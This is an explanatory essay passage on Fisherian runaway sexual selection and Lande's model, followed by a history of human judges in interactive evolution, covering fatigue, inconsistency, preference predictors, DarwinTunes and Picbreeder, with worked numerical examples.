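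A small calculation shows how the two genes become associated. In a population of animals with a single copy of each gene, half carry a gene for an ornament that only males display, and 20% carry a gene that makes females accept only ornamented males. At first, animals with one gene are no more likely than others to carry the other, and females without the choosiness gene mate at random. After one round of mating, 23.6% of the offspring with the ornament gene also carry the choosiness gene, compared with 15.6% of the rest. In the next round, ornamented males again get more than their share of matings, so the choosiness gene spreads with the ornament gene, rising from 20% to 20.4%. This happens even though choosy females have no more young than other females, and the two genes need not be on the same chromosome.

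Veller, Muralidhar and Haig (2020), in *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection*, compare the preference gene to a "greenbeard", a gene that makes its carriers favour other carriers. A female with the preference gene picks a male who is more likely than average to have it too, so the gene helps copies of itself.

### Lande's model

Fisher gave no equations for the runaway. The American biologist Russell Lande supplied them in 1981, using the same methods with which breeders predict the response to selection. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, summarise his model with two equations:

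$$\Delta \bar{z} = \tfrac{1}{2} G \beta \qquad\qquad \Delta \bar{y} = \tfrac{1}{2} B \beta$$

Here $\bar{z}$ is the average male ornament and $\bar{y}$ is the average female preference. $G$ is the genetic variance of the ornament, and $B$ is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. The force of selection on the ornament, $\beta$, combines the effects of mating and survival. The factors of 1/2 appear because selection acts on the ornament only in males.

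Every female finds a mate, and males contribute only genes, so a female's choice does not affect how many young she has. The preference therefore changes only as a correlated response to selection on the ornament, and does not change at all if $B$ is zero.

Suppose the ornament is tail length in centimetres, and each female most prefers a male whose tail is $y$ longer than the average. Then

$$\beta = \frac{\bar{y}}{\nu^2} - \frac{\bar{z} - \theta}{\omega^2}$$

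The first term is the pull of female choice, which is weaker if females tolerate a wide range around their favourite length (a large $\nu$). The second is the pull of survival towards the best length for flying, $\theta$, which is weaker if survival depends little on tail length (a large $\omega$). The two pulls cancel wherever $\bar{y} = \alpha(\bar{z} - \theta)$, with $\alpha = \nu^2/\omega^2$. The equilibria therefore form a line, and for any tail length, some strength of preference will hold it in place.

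What happens to a population that is off the line depends on how fast the preference changes relative to the tail. Dividing one equation by the other gives $\Delta\bar{y}/\Delta\bar{z} = B/G$. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, restate Lande's condition for a runaway as

$$\frac{B}{G} > \alpha + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0 if females judge males against the average, as here, and 1 if they have a fixed ideal length in mind. If $B/G$ is smaller than $\alpha + \varepsilon$, the population returns to the line. If it is larger, preference grows faster than the amount needed to hold the tail in place, and the population moves away from the line at increasing speed.

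Suppose the best tail length for flying is 20 cm, with $\nu^2 = 40$, $\omega^2 = 200$ and $G = 4$. Then $\alpha$ is 0.2, and a preference of 2 cm would hold the average tail at 30 cm. Two populations start with 30 cm tails and a preference of 3 cm, slightly too strong for balance. In the first, $B$ is 0.4, so $B/G$ is 0.1 and the line is stable. In the second, females differ more in taste, which raises $B$ to 1.2 and $B/G$ to 0.3, so the line is unstable.

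In the first generation, $\beta$ is 3/40 − 10/200 = 0.025 in both populations, and tails lengthen by 0.05 cm. The preference rises by 0.005 cm in the first population and by 0.015 cm in the second. It would have to rise by 0.01 cm to keep pace with the longer tails.

| Generation | Stable: average tail (cm) | Stable: preference (cm) | Runaway: average tail (cm) | Runaway: preference (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
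| 0 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 30.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 33.9 | 3.4 | 36.5 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 36.3 | 3.6 | 47.1 | 8.1 |
| 400 | 38.7 | 3.9 | 93.5 | 22.1 |

The stable population settles at 40 cm, twice the best length for flying, so a long ornament doesn't prove a runaway. For the first hundred generations, an observer could hardly tell the two populations apart. A runaway can also shorten tails. If the second population had started with a preference of 1 cm, too weak for balance, its tails would have shrunk faster and faster. Real tails would not reach 93 cm this way, because real genetic variation can run out, while Lande's model keeps it constant.

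Fixed ideals make a runaway much harder. In the example, $B/G$ would have to exceed 1.2 instead of 0.2. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, found that a runaway with fixed ideals requires very large differences between females. Open-ended preferences, where more is always better, were particularly prone to a runaway. In the simulations with fixed ideals in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, the genetic values that evolved never met Lande's condition.

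Populations can diverge without any runaway. Selection brings a stable population back to the line but does not favour any particular point on it, so chance can move the population along it. *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection* (Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues, 2008) extended Lande's model to finite populations and found that this drift can turn them into separate species. Darwin's two flocks of Leicester sheep may have drifted apart in a similar way.

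Lande and Arnold also modeled a female version of the ornament, since many genes for a male's tail affect his sisters' tails too. At first the females' tails change almost as much as the males'. If the population is stable, the females' tails then slowly return to the length that suits females best. Darwin had noticed that females often show a faint form of the male's ornament, and this correlated response would explain it.

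Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model is simpler. It has one gene for the ornament and one for the preference, as in the calculation above, and ornamented males are less likely to survive. It also has a line of equilibria, along which different frequencies of the two genes balance. But a male either has the ornament or lacks it, so the ornament can become more common but not more extreme. Mead and Arnold note that such models therefore cannot produce a runaway trait.

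### The widowbird experiment

A male long-tailed widowbird weighs little more than a sparrow and grows a tail about half a metre long in the breeding season. The females have short tails and raise the young alone. The Swedish biologist Malte Andersson went to the Kenyan highlands in 1981 to test whether females preferred males with longer tails. He told Sridhar (2017), in the interview *Revisiting Andersson 1982*, that he had first thought of peacocks, but the ones he found in Sri Lanka displayed in jungle full of elephants and wild buffalo.

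Stanford University's *Sexual Selection* describes how Andersson caught 36 males with territories and sorted them into nine matched groups of four. In each group he cut one male's tail to about 15 cm and glued the removed feathers to another male, making its tail about 25 cm longer. To control for any effect of the cutting and gluing, he cut a third male's tail and glued it back at its normal length. He only put rings on the fourth.

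In *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird*, Andersson (1982) measured mating success by counting the nests with eggs or young in each territory. The groups did not differ before the operation. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails gained the most new nests and those with shortened tails the fewest. Males with shortened tails kept their territories as long as the others did, which counts against the idea that long tails intimidate rivals. The males' display flights had not changed either, so the females' choices most likely caused the difference in nests.

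Andersson acknowledged the experiment's limits. He could not check who had fathered the chicks, because DNA tests were not yet available, and he did not study why females preferred long tails.

The experiment also could not show a runaway, which is a change in both preference and tail length over many generations, because Andersson measured preference in only one breeding season. Females preferred tails longer than any natural one, but they would do so in a stable population as well as in a runaway. In the worked example, the stable population stops changing at an average tail length of 40 cm, and its females still prefer tails 4 cm longer than that. A researcher would need the genetic variance and covariance, as well as the preference, to tell the two cases apart.

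### Other reasons to prefer an ornament

Females may also prefer an ornament because it indicates a male's condition. In *good genes* models, males in better condition grow larger ornaments, so a choosy female gets healthier offspring as well as attractive sons. The handicap hypothesis explains why males cannot fake the signal. Gibson writes in *Exaggerated Traits and Breeding Success in Widowbirds* that a female can judge a male's quality by his ability to survive despite a trait that could harm him. This works best if the trait harms a weak male more than a strong one.

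For human judges, the equivalent of a good-genes ornament is an appearance that reliably tracks true quality. Fisher's process needs such a link only at the start, if at all. Good-genes selection and Fisher's process can operate together. Mead and Arnold found that a runaway is possible in every type of model they reviewed, including those with good genes, and they criticise biologists for treating the two as alternatives. A preference that began as a sound judgement of health could grow past the point where it is useful.

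*Sensory bias* starts differently, with a taste that exists before the ornament does. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* (2023) gives the example of male guppies, whose red spots attract females that already look for red fruit. To test for such a bias, researchers study whether females also respond to the ornament in related species that lack it. Pryke and Andersson did this in 2002 with the red-shouldered widowbird, whose males have short tails. According to Gibson, they shortened some males' tails and lengthened others, a few far beyond any natural length, and reported a general female bias for long tails. The taste may therefore be older than the long tails of related species, which is hard to explain if the two evolved together from the start, though a runaway could still have followed.

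Even the peacock is a disputed example. *Explaining sex*, a critique of sexual selection theory, cites work by Takahashi and colleagues, who found no sign that peahens preferred more elaborate trains. Their review of earlier studies found that those from the United Kingdom generally supported such a preference, while those from elsewhere did not.

### When choosing has a cost

Lande assumed that being choosy has no drawbacks for a female. Real females may spend time and energy comparing males, or risk meeting a predator. Mead and Arnold explain that adding such drawbacks to the model can reduce the line of equilibria to a single point, sometimes one with no preference and no ornament.

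In the equations, $\beta$ is zero everywhere on the line, so the ornament no longer pushes the preference upwards. If the preference reduces fitness even slightly, it will then decline, and the ornament will shrink with it. This was a serious objection to Fisher's process as an explanation for ornaments that last.

In 1991, Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed how a preference can persist even when choosing slightly reduces fitness. They assumed that mutations more often reduce an elaborate ornament than enlarge it, because there are more ways to spoil a complex structure than to improve it. Maintaining the ornament then requires continued selection, so $\beta$ stays above zero and keeps pushing the preference up. In the stable worked example, suppose mutation shortens the average tail by 0.05 cm a generation. At a tail of 30 cm and a preference of 3 cm, female choice lengthens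 the tail by the same amount, so its length doesn't change. The preference still gains 0.005 cm a generation, enough to offset a small loss of fitness from choosing.

In Price equation terms, losses in transmission give females a lasting reason to choose. Later models in which choosing lowers a female's own reproductive success have produced a wide range of outcomes. Hall and colleagues found that runaways remain possible, and in some models reviewed by Mead and Arnold, ornaments grow and shrink in endless cycles.

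### The search for the genetic correlation

The ornithologist Richard Prum has argued since 2010 that biologists should treat the models of Lande and Kirkpatrick as the null model of mate choice, the explanation to assume until evidence rules it out. These models require only that ornaments and preferences vary and are heritable. Good-genes accounts add the claim that the ornament carries information about quality, which Prum thinks their supporters should have to prove. *Darwin Versus Wallace* (2022) presents this as a challenge to the habit of assuming that every preference is an adaptation. Prum's null model does not require a runaway, since preference and ornament can also become more elaborate by drifting along a stable line.

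But the null model also predicts that genes for ornament and preference are correlated. Greenfield and colleagues (2014), in *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection*, combined published measurements and found significant positive correlations in fewer than 20% of the species studied. The average correlation was only slightly positive. No thorough study that covered several subgroups of a species had found a significant positive correlation.

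Sharma, Wilson and Hosken (2016) replied in *Fisher's sons' effect in sexual selection* that most of the experiments were too small to detect the correlation. The worked example supports them. If the genetic variance of the preference is 8 in the stable population and 24 in the runaway one, the genetic correlations are only 0.07 and 0.12. A researcher would need more than 500 independent pairs of measurements to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12, even if genetic values could be measured directly. Researchers must instead estimate them from relatives, which takes many more animals.

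Hosken and Wilson (2019), in *The problem of measuring trait-preference correlations without disrupting them*, pointed out that mate choice creates these correlations, but experimenters who study inheritance usually decide which animals mate. If they pair the animals at random, recombination removes about half of the association between unlinked genes in each generation.

So the weak correlations do not refute Fisher's process, but they leave little direct evidence for it, and the case for runaway selection in nature rests mainly on the mathematics. Finding a positive correlation would not establish a runaway, because the stable population has one too. The test is whether $B/G$ exceeds $\alpha + \varepsilon$, and Mead and Arnold complained that field researchers had neglected the quantities that matter most in the models.

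### Judges outside the population

A judge at a dog show passes no genes to the dogs, so the judge's choices cannot spread the judge's taste as a female widowbird's choices might spread hers. In Lande's equations, $B$ is therefore zero, so $B/G$ is also zero and can never exceed $\alpha + \varepsilon$. In the worked example, a judge with a constant preference for tails 3 cm above average would lengthen tails from 30 to 35 cm, where the harm to survival would balance the judge's choices.

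If nothing opposes the selection, a judge who always wants slightly more than the average will keep moving the average, and the products can become extreme. But the pace stays constant or falls as variation runs out. A runaway in Fisher's sense also requires the products to make the judge's preference grow.

People can acquire tastes from what they see, so exposure could do the work of inheritance. Let $k$ be the amount by which the average preference rises when the average trait rises by one unit. Since $k$ is then the ratio of the two changes, it takes the place of $B/G$ in Lande's condition, and a runaway requires

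$$k > \alpha + \varepsilon$$

Suppose that judges compare each variant with the current average, and that an extreme ornament carries no penalty. Both terms on the right are then zero, and any positive $k$ makes the change accelerate. If judges instead compare each variant with an ideal, the change accelerates only if the ideal moves further than the product does. An ideal that moves only as far as the product, as when people get used to larger cars, gives $k = 1$ and no acceleration. If judges grow bored with a feature as it spreads, $k$ is negative and their taste pulls the trait back.

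Biologists have modelled feedback through other routes. *Runaway evolution from male-male competition* derives a similar condition for signals that males use to threaten each other, without any female choice. Greenfield and colleagues suggest that processes like Fisher's may sometimes work without a genetic correlation. *Inferred Attractiveness* (2023) models females that acquire their mate preferences culturally instead of inheriting them, which can produce lasting variety in both traits and preferences. Learned tastes therefore need not drive a population to one extreme. A 2026 model of AI users whose tastes shift with the outputs they see applies more directly to human judges.

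Increasingly extreme products are not enough to show that the judges' tastes have changed, because a constant preference for "more" would have the same effect. The tastes have to be measured separately, for example by asking the judges to rate the same variants at the start and again many generations later.

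## Tired and inconsistent judges in interactive evolution, 1986 to 2009

A person breeding pictures on a computer can get through twenty generations in one sitting, whereas cattle breeders needed decades to find out what their judges' choices had done. The program can also record every choice. Interactive evolution therefore let researchers study how judges tire, contradict themselves and change their minds, and test remedies.

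### A person in place of the formula

The British zoologist Richard Dawkins wrote the first program of this kind to illustrate natural selection in his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). It drew *biomorphs*, branching figures shaped by a few numerical genes, such as the number and angle of the branches. The user chose one figure, and the program drew its offspring, with small random changes to the genes. After many rounds Dawkins had figures that looked like insects, though the program contained no description of an insect.

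Dawkins selected variants by eye instead of using a *fitness function*, the formula an ordinary evolutionary program uses to score them. Karl Sims did the same in 1991 with pictures generated by equations. In SBART, a later program that Takagi describes, each equation is a tree of operations, such as addition, cosine and square root. The program applies the tree to each pixel's coordinates to set that pixel's hue, lightness and saturation.

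By the end of 2000, Takagi had collected about 250 papers on interactive evolution. Researchers had used it to fit hearing aids, blend coffee and search image databases. In one test, people adjusted three lights to give a computer-drawn woman a particular mood. Interactive evolution helped people with little or no design experience, but it didn't significantly help experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights themselves.

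### Why sessions end after twenty rounds

Takagi calls fatigue the field's biggest remaining problem. Users seldom continue past 10 or 20 generations, and a screen has room for only a few pictures at once. Sounds are even harder to compare than pictures, because a listener hears them one at a time and has to remember the earlier ones.

A user who judges 20 variants in each of 20 generations makes 400 judgements. *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, a University of Illinois patent, estimates that even moderately sized problems may need a few hundred to a few thousand judgements, and that users may tire within an hour or two. In a population as small as 20, a useful feature can also disappear by chance before anyone has selected for or against it.

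People can still get good results in so few rounds because the target is often large. Takagi counts two outputs as equally good if a user cannot tell them apart, so the search only has to reach an area rather than a single point. He gives the example of designers looking for the next Toyota Camry, who want several cars that make the right impression. The target is smaller for a witness building a suspect's face, who is looking for one particular face.

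A difference that nobody can see doesn't matter in a picture. But two dosing programs that look identical in a demonstration may treat a rare kind of patient differently. Judges selecting by eye can't tell which is better, so selection will stop improving the programs at that point, even though further improvement could save lives.

### Fatigue, slips, context and drift

Fatigue builds up during a session and should lift after a rest. Both monotony and the amount of work contribute to it. In experiments that Takagi describes, listeners compared ways of processing speech. When every variant used the same recording, the differences were easy to hear, but the listeners grew bored. Using many recordings relieved the boredom but made comparison harder. Using one recording for all the variants in a generation and a new one for the next worked best, by a statistically significant margin.

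Those experiments measured how easily people could operate the system and how fast the search converged, but not whether their choices became less accurate as they tired.

A rested judge also sometimes chooses differently on two occasions with no change of taste. The method in the University of Illinois patent detects such contradictions by looking for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, which no single ranking allows. In 15 runs, users compared samples of synthetic speech to tune the program that produced them. With the patent's method, only two of the runs ended with contradictions, and the University of Illinois reports that ordinary interactive evolution did worse. But the method also requires fewer comparisons, which gives users fewer chances to contradict themselves.

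According to Takagi, users score variants against the rest of the current generation, so the same variant can get different scores in different generations. Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi (2006), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users*, built this relative scoring into a simulated user. The simulated user divides the range between the best and worst variants on the screen into five equal bands and scores each variant from 1 to 5.

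Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100 in the first generation and from 70 to 80 in the tenth. A judge who rates variants from 1 to 5 relative to the rest of their generation would give a variant with a quality of 71 a 4 in the first generation and a 1 in the tenth. The best variant would get a 5 both times, so the ratings alone would show no progress.

Having to compare candidates from memory adds to the problem when users cannot see or hear them all at once. In another test from Takagi's survey, the program marked the best sound so far and let listeners replay it whenever they liked. This worked significantly better than leaving them to remember it.

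Drift is a lasting change in what the judge wants. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, used interactive evolution to adapt a robot to its users and found that the users' preferences changed easily during the interaction. Drift is a fault when a witness is trying to recall a face, but it need not be one in design. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, count it as a benefit that a designer can change criteria after noticing useful features that nobody anticipated.

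A judge whose preferences form a circle, choosing A over B at the start and B over A at the end, may have changed taste or made a mistake. Repeating the question several times at the end would distinguish the two, because a judge whose taste has changed will keep choosing B, while a careless one will sometimes go back to A.

### When the variants look alike

Selection makes the variants more alike, so even a rested judge finds them harder to tell apart. Suppose quality in the first generation has a standard deviation of 1, and a judge compares two variants picked at random. One judge responds to every difference but misjudges each variant's quality by a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. Another makes no random errors but cannot see differences smaller than 0.5 and has to guess when they occur.

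| Standard deviation of quality | Noisy judge picks the better of two | Pairs too close for the other judge to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 84% |

By the last row, the noisy judge is right only a little more than half the time and the other is guessing five times out of six, though neither judge has got any worse.

Scoring each generation on its own scale makes the work even harder. In the earlier example, each of the five bands is 20 points wide in the first generation and 2 points wide in the tenth, so the user has to make distinctions ten times as fine to keep using the same scores. Takagi says people cannot tell a 62 from a 63 on a scale of 100 and find it tiring to have to decide. According to the University of Illinois, people also soon get frustrated when repeatedly rating similar items. A converging population therefore causes fatigue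 as well as errors.

### How much inconsistency a search can bear

Takagi nevertheless reports that inconsistency does little harm. When researchers measured how much people's ratings fluctuate and added similar fluctuations to simulated searches, the results changed little. This is plausible because random errors in different directions partly cancel over hundreds of choices, and a search can still reach a large target despite the errors that remain.

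*Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets* (Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, 2009) tested larger errors on a problem with a known answer. The variants were strings of 100 zeros and ones, and a string with more ones was better. A program simulated the user. It counted the ones in nine strings from a population of 100, added a random error to each count and picked the string with the highest result. The population then evolved for ten generations towards strings like the chosen one before the program picked again. The table gives the number of ones in the best string at the end, averaged over 30 runs.

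| Strings shown to the user | No error | Standard deviation of error: 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine with the highest estimated scores | 76.2 | 70.5 | 64.6 | 59.6 |
| Nine at random | 78.7 | 76.3 | 72.5 | 61.8 |
| Nine that differ as much as possible | 78.6 | 76.4 | 72.7 | 64.2 |

In a random starting population, the number of ones has a standard deviation of 5. An error a fifth of that size did little harm as long as the user saw varied strings, but an error as large as the standard deviation ruined the search. The best of 100 random strings has about 62 ones, so the simulated user ended up with roughly what it could have found in the first generation.

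Small errors hurt the top row most. Quiroz and colleagues explain that the highest-scoring strings resemble one another, so a bad pick leads to another set of similar strings and little progress. Takagi's finding therefore depends on how much the variants differ as well as on how consistent the judge is.

The effect of a judge's errors also depends on whether they scatter around a stable aim. Suppose a user has an ideal shade of blue in mind, and in each generation chooses as if it were about one step lighter or darker, at random. Averaged over 20 generations, the choices will typically miss the ideal by less than a quarter of a step. But if the ideal itself moves one step lighter each generation, it ends 20 steps from where it started, and the population follows it.

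### Easier questions

The simplest remedy is a coarser rating scale. Takagi reports that users found a scale with few levels, such as five or seven, significantly less tiring than a fine one. Rounding discards information, but simulations by Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996), in *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, showed no practical harm, because the loss becomes noticeable only after tens or hundreds of generations, long after a human user has stopped.

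*Pairwise choice* uses no scale. The program shows two variants, the user picks one, and the winners meet in further rounds, as in a tennis tournament. This takes seven choices for eight variants and 99 for 100. When Watanabe and colleagues tried it for fitting hearing aids, users needed about as many generations as before but found the comparisons easier.

A knockout tournament gives little information about the order of the losers, since the second-best variant may meet the best in the first round. Even with a 90% chance of winning each comparison, the best of eight variants loses the tournament 27% of the time.

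Users can also take a more active part by locking features. In a program for building faces, they could lock a feature they were happy with, such as the eyes, to keep it from changing in later rounds. Takagi reports that each round took 30% longer with locking, but that the search finished sooner overall and the final face was significantly closer to the target.

Quiroz and colleagues designed their program to save effort by having the user pick only one favourite out of nine. It scores every other string as 100 minus the number of positions where it differs from the favourite. When the user picked in every generation, the program did as well after 20 picks as an ordinary search did after 200 ratings (ten strings in each of 20 generations), which is the tenfold saving they report.

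But the simulated user looked at nine strings before each pick, or 180 in all. A person would make a tenth as many decisions while looking at nearly as many variants. A simulated user cannot tire, so the experiment did not test how much making fewer decisions would reduce fatigue. Takagi's survey gives reason for caution, because two other methods that worked well in simulation did not significantly reduce fatigue with real users.

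Letting the computer run several generations between picks improved the result. With no errors, the best string had 66 to 70 ones when the user picked in every generation, and 76 to 79 when the user picked in every tenth generation. With the longer interval, the computer can change a large population substantially between picks.

Scoring strings by their similarity to the user's favourite can rank a poor string above the perfect one. If the user picks a string with 58 ones, the perfect string differs from it in 42 places and scores only 58. A string that has lost 16 of the favourite's ones scores 84, though it is worse than the favourite. The search can still improve, because some similar strings are slightly better than the favourite, and the user can pick one of them next time.

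### Predicting the user's scores

A program can learn a rule from many choices instead of copying a single one. Kamalian and colleagues did this for the design of microscopic machines. The computer evolved designs towards numerical goals, and every few generations a person could promote a design, demote it or leave it alone. A predictor filled in the person's likely answer, and the person changed it if it was wrong. Its four rules were all for demoting designs, such as those with beams that met at too sharp an angle. It could never predict a promotion, because no simple rule captured what people liked.

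One of the researchers rated 927 designs, and the team tuned the prediction rules to match those ratings. Six people then completed nine runs. The predictions agreed with the user's final rating 77% of the time on average, and users changed 51% fewer ratings than they would have if every design had started as neutral. Agreement averaged 85% in runs by people with experience of such designs and 60% in the others.

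These figures may overstate the predictor's accuracy. It had agreed with only 73% of the ratings that the team used to tune it, and predictors normally do worse on new people. Kamalian and colleagues suspected that some users accepted the predicted rating on the screen unless they strongly disagreed with it. A fair test would have users rate the same designs without any ratings filled in beforehand.

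*Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (Llorà, Sastry and colleagues, 2005) describes a predictor built from pairwise choices, and the University of Illinois patent gives the steps. Suppose a user prefers A to B, B to C, and A to D. The program draws an arrow for each choice. For each variant, it then counts the variants below it, directly or through a chain of arrows, and subtracts the number above it. This gives A a score of 3, B 0, D −1 and C −2. The user never compared C with D, and D ranks higher only because fewer variants are above it.

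The program then uses support vector regression, a standard method, to fit a formula that predicts these scores from the variants' features. It searches for new variants with high predicted scores, shows them to the user alongside older ones, and updates the formula after the user's next choices.

If the user now prefers C to A, the choices form a circle. The program breaks it by deleting the oldest choice, A over B. The order becomes B, C, A, D, so one answer has moved C from last place to second and A from first to third. This correction is right if the user's taste has changed, but if the last answer was a slip, the program has kept the mistake and deleted a sound choice. The patent also allows for asking the user to settle the contradiction, which means one more question to answer.

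Researchers at the University of Illinois claim that the method needs three to seven times fewer evaluations. In their main test, one person worked on a problem like the one with strings of ones, and they compared that person's results with a theoretical estimate for ordinary interactive evolution, not with results from other people using it.

A predictor also needs ratings to learn from, and Henmi and colleagues note that a search may end before the predictor has enough. They proposed starting with a predictor trained on an earlier user who gave similar ratings. In simulations, this helped when the two users were similar but could do harm when they were not. To see how similar real users are, they had 10 or 11 people rate the same 15 items on a five-point scale.

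Two people's ratings typically differed by 1.1 points for micromachine designs, 1.5 for lighting and 1.9 for how much they liked a logo. Random ratings, with all five scores equally likely, would differ by about 2. A predictor borrowed from another user could therefore work for micromachines, but one person's taste in logos seems to be almost no guide to another's. That is also a problem for any system that pools many users' choices.

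### What a predictor does with the user's errors

A few random mistakes barely affect a predictor trained on hundreds of ratings. But if a user never notices a fault, the ratings won't penalize it, and neither will the predictor. The reward models that AI developers train on human preferences inherit errors in the same way.

When a user's taste drifts, a predictor learns from a mixture of old and new preferences. If a user preferred blue designs in the first half of a session and yellow ones in the second, a rule fitted to all the ratings may find no preference for either. Scores can also depend on the generation. The variant with a quality of 71 in the earlier example received a 4 in one generation and a 1 in another, and Takagi notes that such differences act as noise when the program learns. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because they record only which of two variants the user preferred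 when both were available.

The way a program uses its predictions determines whether the user can correct them. In Henmi and colleagues' simulations, the predictor scored 200 variants in a generation and passed the best 18 to the simulated user, along with two from the previous generation. The user could not choose any of the other 182. Quiroz and colleagues' method applies each pick for several generations, so a mistake lasts longer. With nine random strings on display, the largest errors reduced the number of ones by about 4 when the user picked in every generation and by 17 when the user picked in every tenth.

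Showing a random or deliberately varied set lets the user recover from an earlier mistake, but it uses up places on the screen. When the simulated user made no errors and picked in every generation, showing the nine highest-scoring strings led to 70 ones, compared with 66 for nine random strings.

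## Many judges and many generations: Picbreeder and DarwinTunes, 2007 to 2012

People who breed pictures or sounds working alone usually stop after 10 or 20 generations, too soon to show whether their choices would get worse over hundreds. Two online projects avoided this limit by dividing the work among many people. Picbreeder, which opened in 2007, let visitors breed new pictures from one another's pictures. DarwinTunes, which was collecting ratings by 2009, bred one population of short pieces of music for 2,513 generations. If people's choices do get worse over time, the decline should be visible in the records of these two projects.

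### Music chosen by 6,931 listeners

In *Evolution of music by public choice* (2012), MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues studied how far listeners could shape music without a composer. Their program kept a population of 100 loops, each eight seconds long, with four beats to the bar and notes from the Western 12-tone scale. The sounds were plain computer tones. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) explains that real instruments might have swayed the ratings, because some people dislike particular ones, such as the accordion.

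Visitors to a website rated the loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it!" to "I love it!". Once 20 loops had ratings, the program paired the top ten at random, mixed and mutated their musical material, and replaced all 20 with new loops. Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* defines this as one generation. Each generation replaces only a fifth of the population, so 2,513 generations equal about 500 complete turnovers.

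The 6,931 listeners gave 85,533 ratings, and the program made 50,480 loops. Listeners averaged about 12 ratings each, so fatigue can't have affected most of them. But each loop got only 1.7 ratings on average. One or two listeners usually decided whether a loop survived, which made the judging very noisy.

These ratings could not show whether the music was improving, because listeners may score a loop against the others they have just heard. The researchers therefore measured appeal in a separate test, in which volunteers rated loops (2,000 of them, according to New Atlas) without knowing which generation each came from. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that appeal rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off. The clarity of the chords and the complexity of the rhythms, measured with music-analysis software, followed the same pattern.

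The researchers also tested whether the loops would have become more musical without human choice. They had more than 100 first-year biology students rate loops for ten minutes a day during one week of November 2009, and they let other populations reproduce unrated. By generation 100, according to New Atlas, the selected populations had much clearer chords and more complex rhythms than the unselected ones, so the early improvement came from the listeners' choices.

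### Why the music stopped improving

MacCallum and colleagues concluded that the plateau was mostly due to a fall in the fidelity of transmission, meaning that offspring had become less faithful copies of the parents that listeners chose. The program recorded the parents of every loop, so the researchers could use the Price equation to separate the effect of the listeners' choices from the effect of copying. Without that analysis, the plateau could easily be mistaken for a failure of judgement, which might occur if the loops became too alike to rank or the listeners stopped agreeing on what they liked.

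An invented example shows how the calculation separates the effects of weaker selection and worse copying. Suppose that early in the run, the chosen loops score 2.0 points above average for chord clarity and their offspring score 0.5 points below their parents, so clarity rises by 1.5 points a generation. Later, the chosen loops score 1.8 points above average, but their offspring score 1.8 points below their parents, and clarity stops rising. The listeners are choosing nearly as well as before, so weaker selection accounts for 0.2 points of the 1.5-point drop in the rate of improvement, and worse copying accounts for the other 1.3.

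Copying can do more damage as the loops improve, even if the program copies in the same way throughout, because a random change is more likely to spoil a loop with clear chords than a random jumble of notes. According to The Conversation, the plateau was the point where mutation and recombination disrupted the loops as fast as selection improved them. MacCallum told New Atlas that his program's method of reproduction, which takes random pieces from both parents, was less sophisticated than nature's. If a chord needs four particular notes and only one parent has them, a child that takes each note from either parent at random will inherit the whole chord one time in 16.

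Adami (2012) commented on the study in the same journal, in *Adaptive walks on the fitness landscape of music*. According to a summary by the BEACON Center, an American centre for research on evolution, he argued that chord clarity and rhythmic complexity were highly correlated, and that recombination was probably breaking up the loops that combined them well. He also argued that mutations interact, so a change that improves one loop may spoil another.

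Sharon Levy, who teaches music literature at the Juilliard School, told Inside Science that the length of the loops was another limit. Much of what people value in Western music lies in how a composer develops material over a long stretch, and eight seconds is too short for that. She also objected that even a brilliant musician had only the same small influence as every other listener. MacCallum agreed that "more pleasing is not the same as a Mahler symphony".

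Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*, questioned how much DarwinTunes reveals about real music. DarwinTunes altered loops rarely and at random, whereas people who pass on a song change it often and in ways that suit their own minds. They cite experiments in which people learned an artificial language from the previous learner's attempts. Nobody selected the better versions, yet the languages acquired basic properties of real ones because the learners' mistakes were biased in the same direction.

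In such a chain, copying produces the improvement. If musicians had tidied each new loop before the public heard it, the transmission term could have been positive even with the same listeners. The letter does not refute the explanation of the plateau, but it means that a culture with skilled copyists need not stall where DarwinTunes did. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé*, a later review, also concludes that theories of musical change must include the makers of music as well as the audience.

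### Pictures bred by a chain of strangers

Picbreeder gave each user a separate population, whereas DarwinTunes had one for everybody. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how a user saw 15 pictures, picked one or more, and got a new set of 15 bred from them. After any number of rounds, the user could publish a picture on the site, where anyone could *branch* it, meaning breed from a copy and leave the original in place. A small network of mathematical functions generated each picture by computing the brightness and colour of every point from its position. Mutation could add functions and connections, so the pictures could become more intricate over time.

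Branching solved the problem of fatigue by letting users start from other pictures. The median published picture came from a session of 11 generations, which fits what Takagi had found for people working alone, but it had 135 generations behind it in total. By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 pictures, and Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* gives a total of almost 10,000 after seven years.

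An earlier website, the Living Image Project, had all its users vote on a single population, with 300 votes per generation. Secretan and colleagues report that 8,346 votes over 14 months produced only 25 generations, and that users with conflicting tastes had no way to coordinate. DarwinTunes used about 34 ratings per generation, so 8,346 ratings would have been enough for about 245 generations.

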